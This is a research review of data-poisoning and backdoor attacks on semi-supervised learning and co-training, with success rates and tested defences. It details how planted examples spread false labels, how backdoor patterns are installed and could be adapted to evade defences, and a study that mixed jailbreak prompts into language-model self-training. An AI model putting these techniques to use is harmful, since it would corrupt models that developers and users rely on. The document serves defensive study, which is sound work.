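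In *Trust Functions* (2026), Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi replaced confidence with a learned trust score. They trained a small neural network to predict whether a weaker language model, the teacher, had answered a question correctly. The network's input was the teacher's internal activations at the end of its answer. They then used these scores to select answers to new questions, and trained a stronger model, the student, on those answers.

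They also compared selecting examples by confidence with selecting the same number at random, which helps show whether confidence ranking is useful in itself. In the mathematics test, they balanced the random selection by difficulty. The table gives the student's accuracy under each rule.

| Student and task | Random | Confidence | Trust score | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B, general knowledge | 74.7% | 75.1% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
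| Qwen3-14B, general knowledge | 86.0% | 85.7% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics (1.7B teacher) | 26.0% | 25.6% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, chess puzzles | 27.0% | 36.9% | 35.4% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, chess puzzles | 38.1% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

Even without an attacker, confidence was useful for selecting labels in some settings but almost useless in others. In the general-knowledge test, selecting by confidence gave results within half a point of random selection for all eight students. Confidence became more useful when the teacher saw five worked examples before answering. For OLMo2-13B, this raised the student's accuracy to 77.9%. In chess, selecting by confidence beat random selection for seven of the eight students.

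Trust scores did better than plain confidence in most tests, but they didn't always pick the most varied training data. In chess, they favoured easier puzzles, which may help a student at first but could limit what one model teaches the other in co-training.

The study also shows that ECE is a poor guide to selected precision. On one set of mathematics problems, the trust scores had an ECE of 0.14, and 95% of the selected answers were correct. On a harder set, the ECE was lower, at 0.11, but only 69% were correct. The two results also came from different teachers, and a less accurate teacher produces fewer correct answers to select.

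For the general-knowledge results, the network learned from one multiple-choice benchmark and scored answers to questions from five others. Its scores remained useful on those five, and also when it moved from one set of mathematics problems to another. They became less reliable when the type of task changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. Planted examples would change the data in a different way, because an attacker could design them to receive high trust scores.

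Uzunoğlu and colleagues also describe a way to choose a threshold from labelled examples. For each possible threshold, they take the error rate among the *n* labelled examples that pass and add a margin for sampling error,

√(ln(1/δ) / (2*n*)),

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. They then choose the threshold that admits the most labels while keeping this total below a target. In their test, the target was 10% wrong labels. The chosen threshold kept 16.1% of the remaining examples and met the target.

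If 500 labelled examples pass the threshold and 4% of them are wrong, the bound is 9.5% with δ at 5%. With only 12 labelled examples, as in the web-page experiment, the bound would be 35% even if every one were correct. The bound also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution, which is no longer true when an attacker plants examples. Trying many thresholds makes a falsely low bound more likely, and this version doesn't correct for that.

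### Refitting confidence between rounds

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the co-training loop because its model repeatedly labels new data and retrains on it. The model learns each user's preferences from a few comparisons, then labels single responses from a shared pool as ones that user would or wouldn't like.

Training on comparisons creates a problem when responses to different prompts are ranked together. Suppose the model gives the preferred and rejected responses to one prompt scores of 101 and 100, and those to another prompt scores of 1 and 0. Both comparisons are correct, but in a single list of all four responses, the rejected response with a score of 100 ranks far above the preferred one with a score of 1. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues add a penalty during training that pulls the average score of each pair towards zero. The scores in both pairs then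 move towards 0.5 and −0.5, and the two preferred responses rank first.

Calibration turns the model's scores into probabilities, and responses with a high or low enough probability receive pseudo-labels. After each pass through the training data, the method refits the calibration for each user, using only that user's labelled comparisons. False pseudo-labels therefore can't enter the calibration data, but they can still affect the calibration by changing the model's scores. The model also trains on these labelled comparisons, so it may separate them better than it separates new responses, which would make the calibration too optimistic.

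Calibration was refitted both with and without the penalty, but the pseudo-labels were useful only with it. Training on them lowered accuracy for users in the original training group by 2.9 to 6.5 percentage points across four settings without the penalty, and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with the penalty. The difference came from the penalty because it changed the scores. Calibration can't correct their order because it never gives a higher score a lower probability.

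Methods that use a single cut-off depend equally on the ranking. Lee and colleagues prove that a cut-off exists that very probably separates preferred from rejected responses, but their proof assumes that the two groups' scores are already far enough apart.

Xu and colleagues also tested what happens when the unlabelled responses come from different language models than the labelled ones. They first flipped 20% of the preference labels at random to make the task harder. Pseudo-labels raised accuracy by 3.2 points when all the responses came from familiar models, but by only 0.7 points when they all came from unfamiliar ones. Nobody had written those responses to get high scores, so the test shows the effect of unfamiliar data but not of an attack.

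## Attack experiments on unlabelled training data

An attacker who adds a few unlabelled examples to a training set can control how the trained model labels a different example. Experiments published between 2020 and 2023 showed this for image classifiers, often with the attacker controlling only 0.1% or 0.2% of the data. Nearly all attacked a single model that labelled its own data and used a confidence threshold. Published tests of two-view co-training on poisoned data appear to be rare. In the closest test, co-training resisted the attack well, but the attack didn't target the selection of confident examples.

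### A label that spreads from image to image

Carlini's attacker tries to change the label of one chosen image, the target, by planting among the unlabelled images a series that changes gradually from a correctly labelled example into the target. Planting only a copy of the target wouldn't normally work, because the model would label it correctly.

The first planted image is almost identical to the labelled one, so the model soon gives it the same label with high confidence and trains on it. This makes the model more confident about the next image in the series, and the label spreads along the series until it reaches the target. Semi-supervised learning depends on the same process, since it assumes that similar examples usually belong to the same class. In one of Carlini's recorded runs, the model recognised the labelled end of the series after ten epochs (passes through the training data)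 and began to give the target the wrong label at epoch 80.

Carlini tested the attack on three image collections: CIFAR-10, SVHN (about 600,000 photographs of house numbers) and STL-10, which has 1,000 labelled images and 100,000 unlabelled ones from a slightly different source. On CIFAR-10, 0.1% of the data is about 50 images. The main tests covered FixMatch, UDA and MixMatch. MixMatch labels an image by averaging a model's predictions on several altered copies of it. The table totals the results across all the datasets.

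| Successful attacks | 0.1% poisoned | 0.2% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 13 of 24 | 17 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| UDA | 10 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| FixMatch | 20 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| All three | 67% | 81% | 91% |

The poisoned models were as accurate overall as clean ones, so an operator who checked only test accuracy would have noticed nothing.

Each combination of method, dataset and amount of poison had only eight trials, so seven successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 47% to nearly 100%. For MixMatch on the house-number dataset with 40 seed labels, Carlini reports four successes in one comparison and six in another that used different images.

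A larger test paired 40 starting images with 40 targets and trained a separate FixMatch model for each of the 1,600 pairs. To save time, Carlini used half of the unlabelled data and a quarter of the usual number of epochs. The attack succeeded for 51% of the pairs. Attacks with the target label "bird" or "cat" succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 25% for "horse". Some images were much easier to attack than others, and Carlini found no explanation.

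### Why the better methods were easier to poison

Carlini also compared seven training methods on CIFAR-10, with 250 seed labels and 0.2% of the unlabelled data poisoned. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against the three newest methods but rarely against the four older ones, which were only about 60% accurate. When Carlini weakened the newer methods by shortening their training and using a smaller network, the attack worked less often on them too.

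Carlini suggests that the better methods extract more meaning from unlabelled data. A method that can't reliably carry correct labels from one example to the next can't carry a false one either. The classifiers in the web-page experiment had error rates of 5% to 13%, closer to those of the vulnerable methods than to those of the resistant ones, but they classified text and worked very differently.

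Adding seed labels also raises accuracy, but it made attacks less successful on CIFAR-10 and had no consistent effect on the house numbers. On CIFAR-10, with 0.1% of the data poisoned, attacks on the three newest methods succeeded in 17 of 24 trials with 40 seed labels, 16 with 250 and 10 with 4,000. On the house numbers, the counts were 18, 14 and 16. FixMatch gained no protection on either dataset, since the attack still worked in seven of eight trials with 4,000 seed labels.

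An attacker with access to the seed labels needs to change very few of them. In *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, Liu, Si and colleagues studied label propagation, which passes labels between similar examples. On a task of telling two handwritten digits apart, with 50 labelled images, flipping two labels raised the error rate to about 50%, no better than guessing. Each flipped label changed the predictions for a group of unlabelled neighbours.

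### What the attacker needs to know

The main attack's path begins at a labelled image that the attacker knows. Carlini also tested an attacker who knows no labelled images, and who instead chose a starting image from the desired class and hoped the model would label it correctly. This attack produced the desired label in 17 of 48 trials with 0.5% of the data poisoned, and in 24 of 48 with 1%.

Carlini reports that the target still received a wrong label in all of these trials. Sometimes an image in the middle of the path passed the confidence threshold first, with a label that belonged to neither end, and that label then spread in both directions. An attacker therefore needs less knowledge to cause any wrong label than to cause a particular one.

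An attacker also benefits from knowing the model's initial parameters. Carlini poisoned 0.1% of the data used to continue training a model whose parameters the attacker knew, and the attack succeeded in eight of ten trials. The model quickly mislabelled the target because the attacker could start the path of poisoned examples close to it. The same attack could be relevant to co-training systems whose models continue from their previous state each round, if an outsider can obtain that state.

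### Backdoors and conflicting pseudo-labels

Carlini's attack changes the label of one image, whereas a backdoor affects any image that contains the attacker's pattern. Connor and Emanuele (2022) tested backdoor attacks on FixMatch with 250 seed labels from CIFAR-10 in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*. The attacker added a pattern to 500 images from one class, or 1% of the training data, and altered the images to make their usual features harder to recognise.

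When the alterations were moderate, the pattern caused FixMatch to mistake 93.6% of test images from other classes for the target class. The same attack on a model trained with correct labels for every image had a success rate of 82.6%. When the pattern was the only alteration, the rates were 73.7% for FixMatch and 32.9% for the fully labelled model. Each figure is an average of five runs, one for each of five target classes. Success against FixMatch varied widely between classes when the alterations were weak.

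Strong alterations made the attack on the fully labelled model even more effective but caused the attack on FixMatch to fail. In ordinary supervised training, every planted image keeps its dataset label, however strange the image looks. FixMatch uses predicted labels instead, and the heavily altered images received confident labels from many different classes.

The attack fails when the planted images' pseudo-labels are spread evenly over the classes, because the pattern then carries no information about the label. Suppose FixMatch labels 450 of the 500 planted images "horse". The pattern then predicts "horse" with 90% accuracy, and the network can reduce its training loss by relying on it. If each of the ten classes instead gets 50 of the labels, only 10% are "horse", the same as for images without the pattern, so the network learns to ignore it.

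The successful attacks had a tipping point. The backdoor stayed weak for many training steps while the share of planted images with the attacker's desired label rose slowly. Then nearly all the planted images took that label within a short time, including some that the network had confidently assigned to other classes. Connor and Emanuele explain that the network had begun to use the pattern itself as evidence for the label, so each image that changed label strengthened that evidence and made the remaining images more likely to change too.

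The recurrence *e* = *a* + *be* can't reproduce this jump, because its feedback rate *b* is constant. In these experiments, the feedback apparently grew as the pattern became a better predictor. An operator who extrapolated from the early error rate would therefore have underestimated the damage.

The attack was sensitive to the share of strongly altered images. In one set of tests, Connor and Emanuele replaced 5% of the moderately altered images with strongly altered ones, and the attack became slightly more effective because the few confusing images made the network rely more on the pattern. When they replaced 25%, the attack failed.

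### Correct pseudo-labels can still install a backdoor

In *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr poisoned only 0.2% of the training data, or 100 images on CIFAR-10. Their planted images also came from the target class, and the attack relied on the model labelling them correctly. The repeated pattern was then easier for the network to learn than the varied appearance of, say, horses. The attack therefore doesn't need any false pseudo-labels during training. The model makes mistakes later, when the attacker adds the pattern to images from other classes.

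The table gives the share of those images that the model then assigned to the target class. ReMixMatch is a later version of MixMatch, and FlexMatch adjusts its confidence threshold for each class.

| Backdoor success | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 96.8% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 92.8% |
| ReMixMatch | 84.3% | 51.1% | 82.2% | 97.1% |
| UDA | 81.5% | 95.5% | 57.1% | not reported |
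| FixMatch | 88.1% | 97.1% | 92.4% | 91.8% |
| FlexMatch | 87.9% | 50.1% | 49.8% | not reported |

The attack on UDA with CIFAR-10 poisoned only 0.1% of the training data. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 1.5 percentage points, and it rose on CIFAR-10 with FixMatch. Three earlier backdoor attacks mostly failed under the same conditions, largely because semi-supervised methods distort their training images heavily, which destroys many trigger patterns. The success rates therefore depend on the design of the attack as well as the weakness of the training method.

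Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that planting too many images weakened the backdoor. In three combinations of method and dataset, the attack worked best with roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of the data poisoned. When more images were planted, some received other labels, and the conflicting labels trained the network to ignore the pattern. This limit doesn't apply to every attack, since Connor and Emanuele succeeded with 1% using different images and a different pattern.

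In co-training, an attacker could publish genuine course pages that all contain an unusual phrase. Selected precision would not reveal this attack, because labelling these pages as course pages is correct. Suppose six of them are among the 63 positive examples at the end of the web-page experiment, and none of the 189 negative examples contains the phrase. A naive Bayes classifier that records only whether the phrase occurs, and adds one to each count to avoid zeros, would estimate the phrase's frequency as 7/65 on course pages and 1/191 on other pages. The phrase would then multiply the odds of "course page" by about 21. If the attacker later added it to a conference page that the classifier had given a 5% probability of being a course page, that probability would rise to 52%.

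### Attackers inside a shared training system

In federated learning, many devices or organisations train a model together without sharing their data. *Poisoning Semi-supervised Federated Learning via Unlabeled Data* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) studies a version in which a central server holds the few labelled examples and the participants hold unlabelled ones. Each participant labels its own data with the current shared model, keeps the labels above a confidence threshold, trains on them and returns an updated model. The server combines the returned models into the next shared model and sends it out.

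Liu and colleagues describe three attacks by participants. In the first, the attacker plants slightly distorted examples so that the shared model's labels drift away from the correct ones. They report that altering 0.1% of the unlabelled data was enough to make the model misclassify a chosen example. In the second, the attacker changes the pseudo-labels on its own device, for example from "dog" to "cat". In the third, the attacker sends back a harmful model update. Only the first attack relies entirely on altered unlabelled data, so it is the only one that resembles an attack by someone who uploads files to the internet.

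The second attack would matter for co-training if two organisations each held one view and exchanged labels. A dishonest partner could then send false labels without having to make a model produce them. Liu and colleagues argue that label flipping can get stronger in a federated system, because a damaged shared model gives everyone worse labels in the next round. The server can't easily detect this because it doesn't have the correct labels for the participants' data.

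### Experiments since 2024

The published success rates come from systems dating from 2020 to 2023, most of them undefended. No attack from 2025 or 2026 appears to replace the image experiments directly. Newer defences, such as the one in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025), target existing backdoor attacks on semi-supervised learning. Newer attack research has moved to other ways of learning from unlabelled data. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026), for example, concerns models that group similar images without predicting predefined classes.

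Some of this work tests models that keep learning from the inputs they receive after deployment. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) reports that poisoned inputs easily misled two plain self-training methods, which don't filter what they learn from. Methods that also keep a running average of past models were harder to attack. The paper also argues that earlier research overstated the danger, because an attacker who can't see other users' data has trouble affecting the predictions on it.

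Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied language models that generate their own labels for mathematics questions. A model answers each question 64 times, treats the most common answer as correct and learns to give it more often. Khattar and colleagues added 60 jailbreak prompts, which are written to obtain harmful answers, for every 100 mathematics questions.

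Training mostly strengthened whatever each model already tended to do. One small model complied with 41% of the harmful prompts in one collection before training and 3% afterwards. Another model's compliance rate on a different collection rose from 82% to 94%. In all 15 combinations of model and prompt collection, the model ended up worse at mathematics than it would have been without the added prompts. In the worst case, accuracy was 0% instead of 14%.

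The models learned refusal more strongly than compliance. Khattar and colleagues explain that refusals tend to end in the same few words, so the 64 votes agree, whereas harmful answers vary. This resembles the backdoor results, in which planted examples had little effect unless their pseudo-labels agreed. But an attacker who supplies more than a third of the training prompts has far more control than one who plants 0.1% of the images.

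In security applications, where attackers have an obvious motive, the available evidence comes from other methods. Carlini cites an attack on a supervised spam filter that reduced accuracy to chance by altering 1% of the training data. *ADAPT* (2025) uses pseudo-labels to keep a malware detector up to date as malware changes. It describes "self-poisoning" as a common effect of pseudo-labelling, but uses the term for error reinforcement without an attacker.

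### Two-view co-training on an altered citation network

The most direct evidence comes from Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *CoG*, who used co-training as a defence. They classified research papers by topic, using each paper's content as one view and the citation network as the other. In each round, both models added their 250 most confident labels to a shared training set, with quotas that preserved the balance of classes. If both models selected the same paper but gave it different labels, the system kept the more confident label. The final system averaged the two models' predictions.

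The attack, called Metattack, altered citations before training to lower overall accuracy. In the attacked citation networks, the number of altered citations was 20% of the total. The table compares a graph neural network trained alone with the same network co-trained with a model that uses only the content of the papers.

| Accuracy | Graph network alone, clean | Graph network alone, attacked | Co-trained pair, clean | Co-trained pair, attacked |
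|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.5% | 59.6% | 84.1% | 76.7% |
| Citeseer | 72.0% | 62.0% | 75.1% | 71.9% |
| Pubmed | 87.2% | 77.4% | 87.6% | 86.0% |

Co-training prevented most of the loss on all three datasets. In another pairing on Cora, the second model built its own network of similar papers from their content and ignored the citations, so the attack couldn't affect it. It reached 71.1% alone, but the co-trained pair reached 76.9%, which suggests that the damaged graph network contributed useful information. Wu and colleagues also found that the pair improved greatly over the co-training rounds, especially on attacked data, so the benefit didn't come only from averaging two models.

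The protection depended on having a view that the attacker hadn't altered. Co-training the graph network with a second model that also relied on citations helped little, as did averaging two graph networks without co-training.

This evidence is less reassuring when an attacker wants a co-training system to select particular examples, because Metattack doesn't try to push chosen papers to the top of the confidence ranking. Wu and colleagues also tested an attack that split its changes between content and citations. Co-training still did well, but they had adapted that attack to the content model, not to the co-training loop. They note that selecting examples makes the whole process hard to attack with gradient-based methods, which use the slope of the loss to work out changes. A simpler attack, such as a path of planted examples, doesn't need gradients.

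The selection was also unusually broad. Cora has about 1,990 unlabelled papers, so each model took about an eighth of them in the first round, and all could enter the training set within four rounds. A few planted papers couldn't have filled all the selected places, as they could with a small K. The system also began with correct labels for a tenth of the papers, compared with 12 seed labels for the web pages.

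### From a threshold to top-K selection

In Carlini's path attack, each planted example must enter training before the next one can. With a confidence threshold of 0.95, the label stops spreading if the model assigns it only 0.90 confidence on the next image, and Carlini saw some labels spread along nearly the whole path and then stall. Under top-K selection, a stalled example could still enter in a later round if the competing examples had lower confidence, unless the run ended first.

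The examples early in the path should pass either rule easily, because a near copy of a seed example normally gets a high score. Whether top-K selection also picks the later ones depends on K and on how many examples the models can choose from. When a system selects half of its unlabelled data, as Lang and colleagues' system does in the first round, top-K selection is hardly stricter than a threshold.

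Blum and Mitchell's small pool is a much greater obstacle. If the attacker adds a path of ten pages to the 776 unlabelled ones, each planted page has at most a 39% chance of entering the pool, because at most 307 pages ever do. The chance that all ten enter is less than 1 in 10,000. With five copies of each page, the chance that at least one copy of every page enters would rise to about 36%, but planted pages would then make up 6% of the unlabelled set instead of just over 1%.

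Backdoor attacks should transfer to small-pool co-training more easily than path attacks do, because their planted examples don't depend on a particular order. If only four of ten planted examples enter the pool, the classifier can still learn the pattern from those four, provided that they rank highly enough to be selected.

An attack also depends on how the model spreads labels. FixMatch trains on altered copies of each image, which makes it more likely to give nearby images the same label. Naive Bayes has no such step, but it can carry a label between pages that share words. For example, a label can pass from a page containing "handouts" to one containing "handouts" and "syllabus", and then to one containing only "syllabus". Carlini's results make such a path plausible in text but provide little evidence of how often it would work.

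### Permanent labels and the tipping point

The tipping point depends on FixMatch relabelling its data throughout training. Planted images that first received other labels could switch to the desired one once the network had begun to rely on the pattern. Under the original co-training rule, a selected example keeps its first label, so a planted page that enters with another label weakens the link between the pattern and the desired label for the rest of training.

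Permanent labels might therefore prevent some backdoors from reaching a tipping point, but they would also slow recovery from a successful backdoor. Co-training systems that choose all their labels again each round are closer to FixMatch, so the backdoor results should apply to them more directly.

An epoch in FixMatch isn't equivalent to a co-training round, because a co-training classifier may complete its whole training within one round. In Carlini's recorded run, the label took about 70 epochs to travel from the seed example to the target. In co-training, a label could move several steps in one round, up to the number of places available. The FixMatch timing therefore doesn't imply that a run of 30 co-training rounds is too short for the attack.

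### Deceiving one view or both

Whether a second view blocks a false label depends on who can add examples to the training data.

| Selection rule | What the attacker needs in order to add a false label |
|---|---|
| Either classifier can add to a shared set | One deceived classifier |
| Each classifier labels only for its partner | One deceived classifier, whose partner then trains on the false label |
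| The more confident classifier settles conflicts | One deceived classifier, unless the other selects the same example with higher confidence |
| Both classifiers must agree | Two deceived classifiers |

Under the first three rules, a second view does little to stop false labels from being selected. It helps mainly afterwards, if the partner classifier has enough correct labels to outweigh the false ones. This may have happened in Wu and colleagues' experiment, where the content of the papers remained reliable. *Multi-View Learning in the Presence of View Disagreement* (2012) suggests a limit to this protection. In a small artificial example without an attacker, conventional co-training performed poorly once the two views disagreed on more than about 40% of examples. An attacker who corrupts one view of a few chosen pages would stay far below that level and might still get those pages mislabelled.

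Changing the final prediction can be harder than adding a false label. In the unusual-phrase example, the page-based classifier gave the conference page a 52% probability of being a course page. If the hyperlink-based classifier still gives it 5%, multiplying and rescaling their probabilities gives a combined probability of about 5%. To change the final prediction, the attacker would have to use much stronger wording or change the hyperlink-based classifier's output too.

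In experiments that altered inputs only after training, the effect of an attack depended on how many views it altered and on the model's design. In *Adversarial Attacks for Multi-view Deep Models* (2020), altering one view of a twelve-view network fooled it at most 0.41% of the time, while altering all twelve fooled it up to 31% of the time. A single view has far more influence in a model with only two. *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared three systems on the same data with one randomly chosen view under attack, and their accuracies were 89%, 74% and 11%.

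## Defences tested by experiment

Defences have reduced the success rate of some attacks on unlabelled data from over 90% to almost zero, in tests on image classifiers where a single model labels its own data. None of the main experiments described here includes a poisoning attacker who adapted to the defence, and the experiments on methods built for co-training include no poisoning at all. A developer can protect the data that enters training, the rule that selects labels, or the differences between the two co-trained models.

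### Watching how predictions change during training

Carlini found general-purpose defences poorly suited to attacks on unlabelled data. Retraining a poisoned model on clean labelled data could help, but developers use semi-supervised learning because they have few labels. Differentially private training, which limits how much a model learns from any one example, protects against only a handful of planted examples, and the path attack on CIFAR-10 used about 50.

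Carlini therefore looked for ways to flag a few suspicious images for a person to check. Checking is easier than labelling. If the classes are dog breeds, for example, the checker only has to decide whether a picture looks anything like a dog, not which breed it shows.

The simplest test searches for images that are pixel-by-pixel blends of two others, like those planted in the main attack, and it found them in under ten minutes. It can't detect planted images made with a generative model, which changes the content of the picture gradually from one image to the next. That version of the attack succeeded in nine of ten trials with 1% of the data poisoned. Grouping similar images and removing the largest group also stopped the main attack, but Carlini expects that small shifts or colour changes would defeat this defence.

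Carlini's stronger defence monitors training. The predicted label of an honest image depends on many other images, but that of a planted image depends mostly on its neighbours along the path. The developer records the model's prediction for every unlabelled example after each epoch. If one example influences another, a change in the first prediction should be followed by a similar change in the second an epoch later. Here is an invented example:

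| Probability of "course page" | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted page A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Planted page B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Honest page C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Page A's first two changes are 0.4 and 0.4, and page B's last two are the same. In a simplified version of Carlini's score, the squared distance between these pairs is 0, which indicates strong influence. Page C's last two changes are 0.2 and 0.1, so their squared distance from page A's first two is 0.13. The method averages each example's five lowest scores and flags examples whose average is unusually low.

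In a FixMatch run with 0.2% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, honest images scored about 0.02 on average, and every planted image scored below 0.0002. Carlini reports that the method separated planted from honest images perfectly in every task where the attack succeeded. When the attack failed, the method still caught every planted image but also flagged 0.1% of the honest ones, about 50 images on CIFAR-10. Removing these honest images had no significant effect on accuracy. The honest images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of one another, so their predictions moved together.

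The main drawback is that training takes twice as long, because the developer has to train once to find the planted examples and again without them.

Carlini didn't test an attacker who knew about the monitoring, and expects future attacks to defeat it. Such an attacker might plant examples whose predictions also depend on many clean ones. Carlini didn't test backdoors either. A backdoor that relies on correct pseudo-labels needs no path, so its planted images may behave much like other images of their class.

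A co-training operator could keep the same record for each classifier after every round. But the web-page experiment used so few labels that one new label could shift the predictions for many pages. The predictions for legitimate pages might then seem to follow one another, making planted pages harder to pick out.

### Disrupting the backdoor pattern

Two later defences change the images or the training method instead of looking for planted examples. Both target the backdoor attack by Shejwalkar and colleagues, which uses a pattern repeated across the whole image. The repetition helps the pattern survive the heavy distortions used in semi-supervised training, but it also makes the pattern recognisable as fine, regular detail.

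*Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (Lee, Kao and colleagues, 2024) introduced UPure, which alters every unlabelled image before training. It converts each image into frequencies, where low frequencies describe broad shapes and high frequencies describe fine detail. It then adds random noise to the high frequencies and converts the result back. The developer doesn't need to know which images are poisoned and needs no extra clean data.

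Backdoor Invalidator, the method in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, has three parts. The first blurs the images to weaken the pattern. Early in training, when networks usually learn backdoors, the second replaces ordinary pseudo-labels with complementary ones, which only rule classes out. The network then has to link the pattern to the exclusion of every class except "horse", which is harder than linking it directly to "horse".

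The third part blends confidently labelled images with seed images and mixes their labels in the same proportions, always giving the seed image at least half the weight. If a planted horse makes up 30% of a blend and a correctly labelled bird 70%, the blended image still contains the pattern, but its label is mostly "bird". Over many blends, the pattern gets conflicting labels, which weakens the backdoor.

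The table shows results for FixMatch with 0.2% of the training data poisoned. The two teams ran separate experiments, so small differences between the methods mean little.

| Defence and dataset | Backdoor success, undefended | Backdoor success, defended | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPure, CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 0.0% | 92.8% | 91.1% |
| UPure, SVHN | 98.8% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 96.5% |
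| UPure, STL-10 | 99.6% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 91.2% |
| UPure, CIFAR-100 | 99.2% | 0.0% | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| Backdoor Invalidator, CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 2.5% | 94.2% | 93.4% |
| Backdoor Invalidator, SVHN | 97.1% | 0.5% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Backdoor Invalidator, STL-10 | 92.4% | 1.2% | 91.8% | 92.3% |
| Backdoor Invalidator, CIFAR-100 | 91.8% | 3.2% | 71.1% | 65.4% |

UPure did less well with ReMixMatch. On CIFAR-10, it only reduced backdoor success from 83.7% to 29.6%. On CIFAR-100, it stopped the backdoor but lowered clean accuracy from 72.6% to 61.8%. Lee and colleagues suspect the cause is a step in ReMixMatch that adjusts the predicted balance of classes. A defence tested with one training method may therefore work less well with another.

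*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* reports that its defence reduced average backdoor success from 84.7% to 1.8%. It states in its abstract that the method doesn't sacrifice clean accuracy, but on CIFAR-100 the defence lowered clean accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. The method also depends on having enough seed labels. With only four per class on CIFAR-10, backdoor success was still just 3.2%, but clean accuracy was 78.1%, compared with 93.4% with 400 per class.

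When each part of the defence was tested alone on CIFAR-10, complementary labels reduced backdoor success the most, to 1.2%, but lowered clean accuracy to 86.4%. Blurring gave 8.9% backdoor success and 92.6% accuracy, and blending gave 26.7% and 93.9%. All three together gave 2.5% and 93.4%. Blending therefore helps the full method mainly by restoring accuracy.

The defence weakened as the attacker poisoned more of the target class. On CIFAR-100, backdoor success rose from 3.2% to 21.3% when the attacker poisoned every image in that class. Those images make up only 1% of the dataset, but an attacker could rarely supply every example of a class.

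### Does retraining on clean labels remove a backdoor?

The two teams got very different results from ordinary fine-tuning, in which a developer continues to train the poisoned model on clean labelled data. In Lee and colleagues' test with FixMatch on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning reduced backdoor success from 97.5% to 3.6% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 92.4%. In *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, fine-tuning reduced backdoor success only from 93.8% to 86.5%.

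One likely reason is that Lee and colleagues gave the fine-tuning method extra clean examples, whereas the other team reused the seed labels from the original training. The poisoned model already fitted those labels, so training on them again may have changed it little. If this explanation is right, a co-training operator with 12 seed labels would gain little from reusing them, but a separate set of clean labels could be valuable.

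### How an attacker might adapt the pattern

The tests used fixed patterns that weren't redesigned to get past either defence. An attacker who knew about UPure could try a coarser pattern made of broad bands, because UPure leaves low frequencies unchanged to preserve most of the recognisable content. A coarse pattern might also survive blurring. Complementary labels and blending could still weaken it, since neither depends on how fine the pattern is, but this would need testing.

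The right settings for Backdoor Invalidator also depend on the attack. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* recommends stronger settings against stronger attacks and reports that one of the two most effective patterns needed less blurring than the other. A developer who doesn't know whether the data contains a pattern, or which kind, has to guess the settings. Too little blurring leaves the backdoor in place, and too much removes useful detail.

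Neither image filter applies directly to web pages, because an unusual phrase has no fine visual detail to blur. Complementary labels and blending might transfer more easily to text, but only complementary labels would fit simply into a naive Bayes classifier. They would also need many classes to be useful, because with two classes "not a course page" means the same as "other".

### Replacing confidence with mutual information

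Changing the selection rule is a more direct response to the weakness of top-K selection. *TRiCo* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests this in a co-training system that, like Meta Co-Training, gets its two views of each image from two pre-trained models. Each view's classifier labels images for the other classifier.

TRiCo uses mutual information instead of confidence to decide which labels to accept. Each classifier predicts the same image five times while randomly switching off parts of its network. Mutual information measures how much these predictions differ. It equals the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, where entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is.

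Suppose half of the predictions give a page a 99% probability of being a course page, and the other half give it 1%. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 0.693. Each prediction has an entropy of only 0.056, so the mutual information is 0.637. If every prediction is instead 60%, the mutual information is 0, even though confidence is low.

High mutual information therefore indicates that the classifier's answer is unstable. Yet the published formula accepts labels whose mutual information is above the threshold, which would keep the least stable labels and contradict the stated aim of selecting reliable ones. The inequality may be a misprint, which anyone implementing the method would need to check.

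On CIFAR-10 with 250 seed labels, 1.74% of the pseudo-labels TRiCo accepted were wrong. A confidence threshold of 0.95 gave an error rate of 3.47%, and one of 0.99 gave 2.06%. The comparison doesn't include how many pseudo-labels each rule accepted, so TRiCo's advantage could come partly from accepting fewer.

In a second test, with 4,000 seed labels, TRiCo reached 95.9% accuracy, barely more than the 95.8% from a confidence threshold of 0.75. A threshold of 0.90 gave 87.5%. The 87.5% is hard to reconcile with the first test, where thresholds above 0.90 gave about 95% accuracy with far fewer seed labels. There is therefore only weak evidence that mutual information is better than a well-chosen confidence threshold.

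TRiCo also finds small changes to each view that make a classifier as undecided as possible, then trains the classifier to be confident about the altered version. A third component, the "teacher", adjusts the selection threshold and the weights of the training losses according to how well the classifiers do on held-out seed labels. Training took 2.2 times as long per epoch as FixMatch on CIFAR-10 and used about 1.6 times as much memory.

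He et al. tested TRiCo on altered images, common image corruptions and unbalanced classes. They didn't test it against attackers who poison the training data, whether or not those attackers know about TRiCo.

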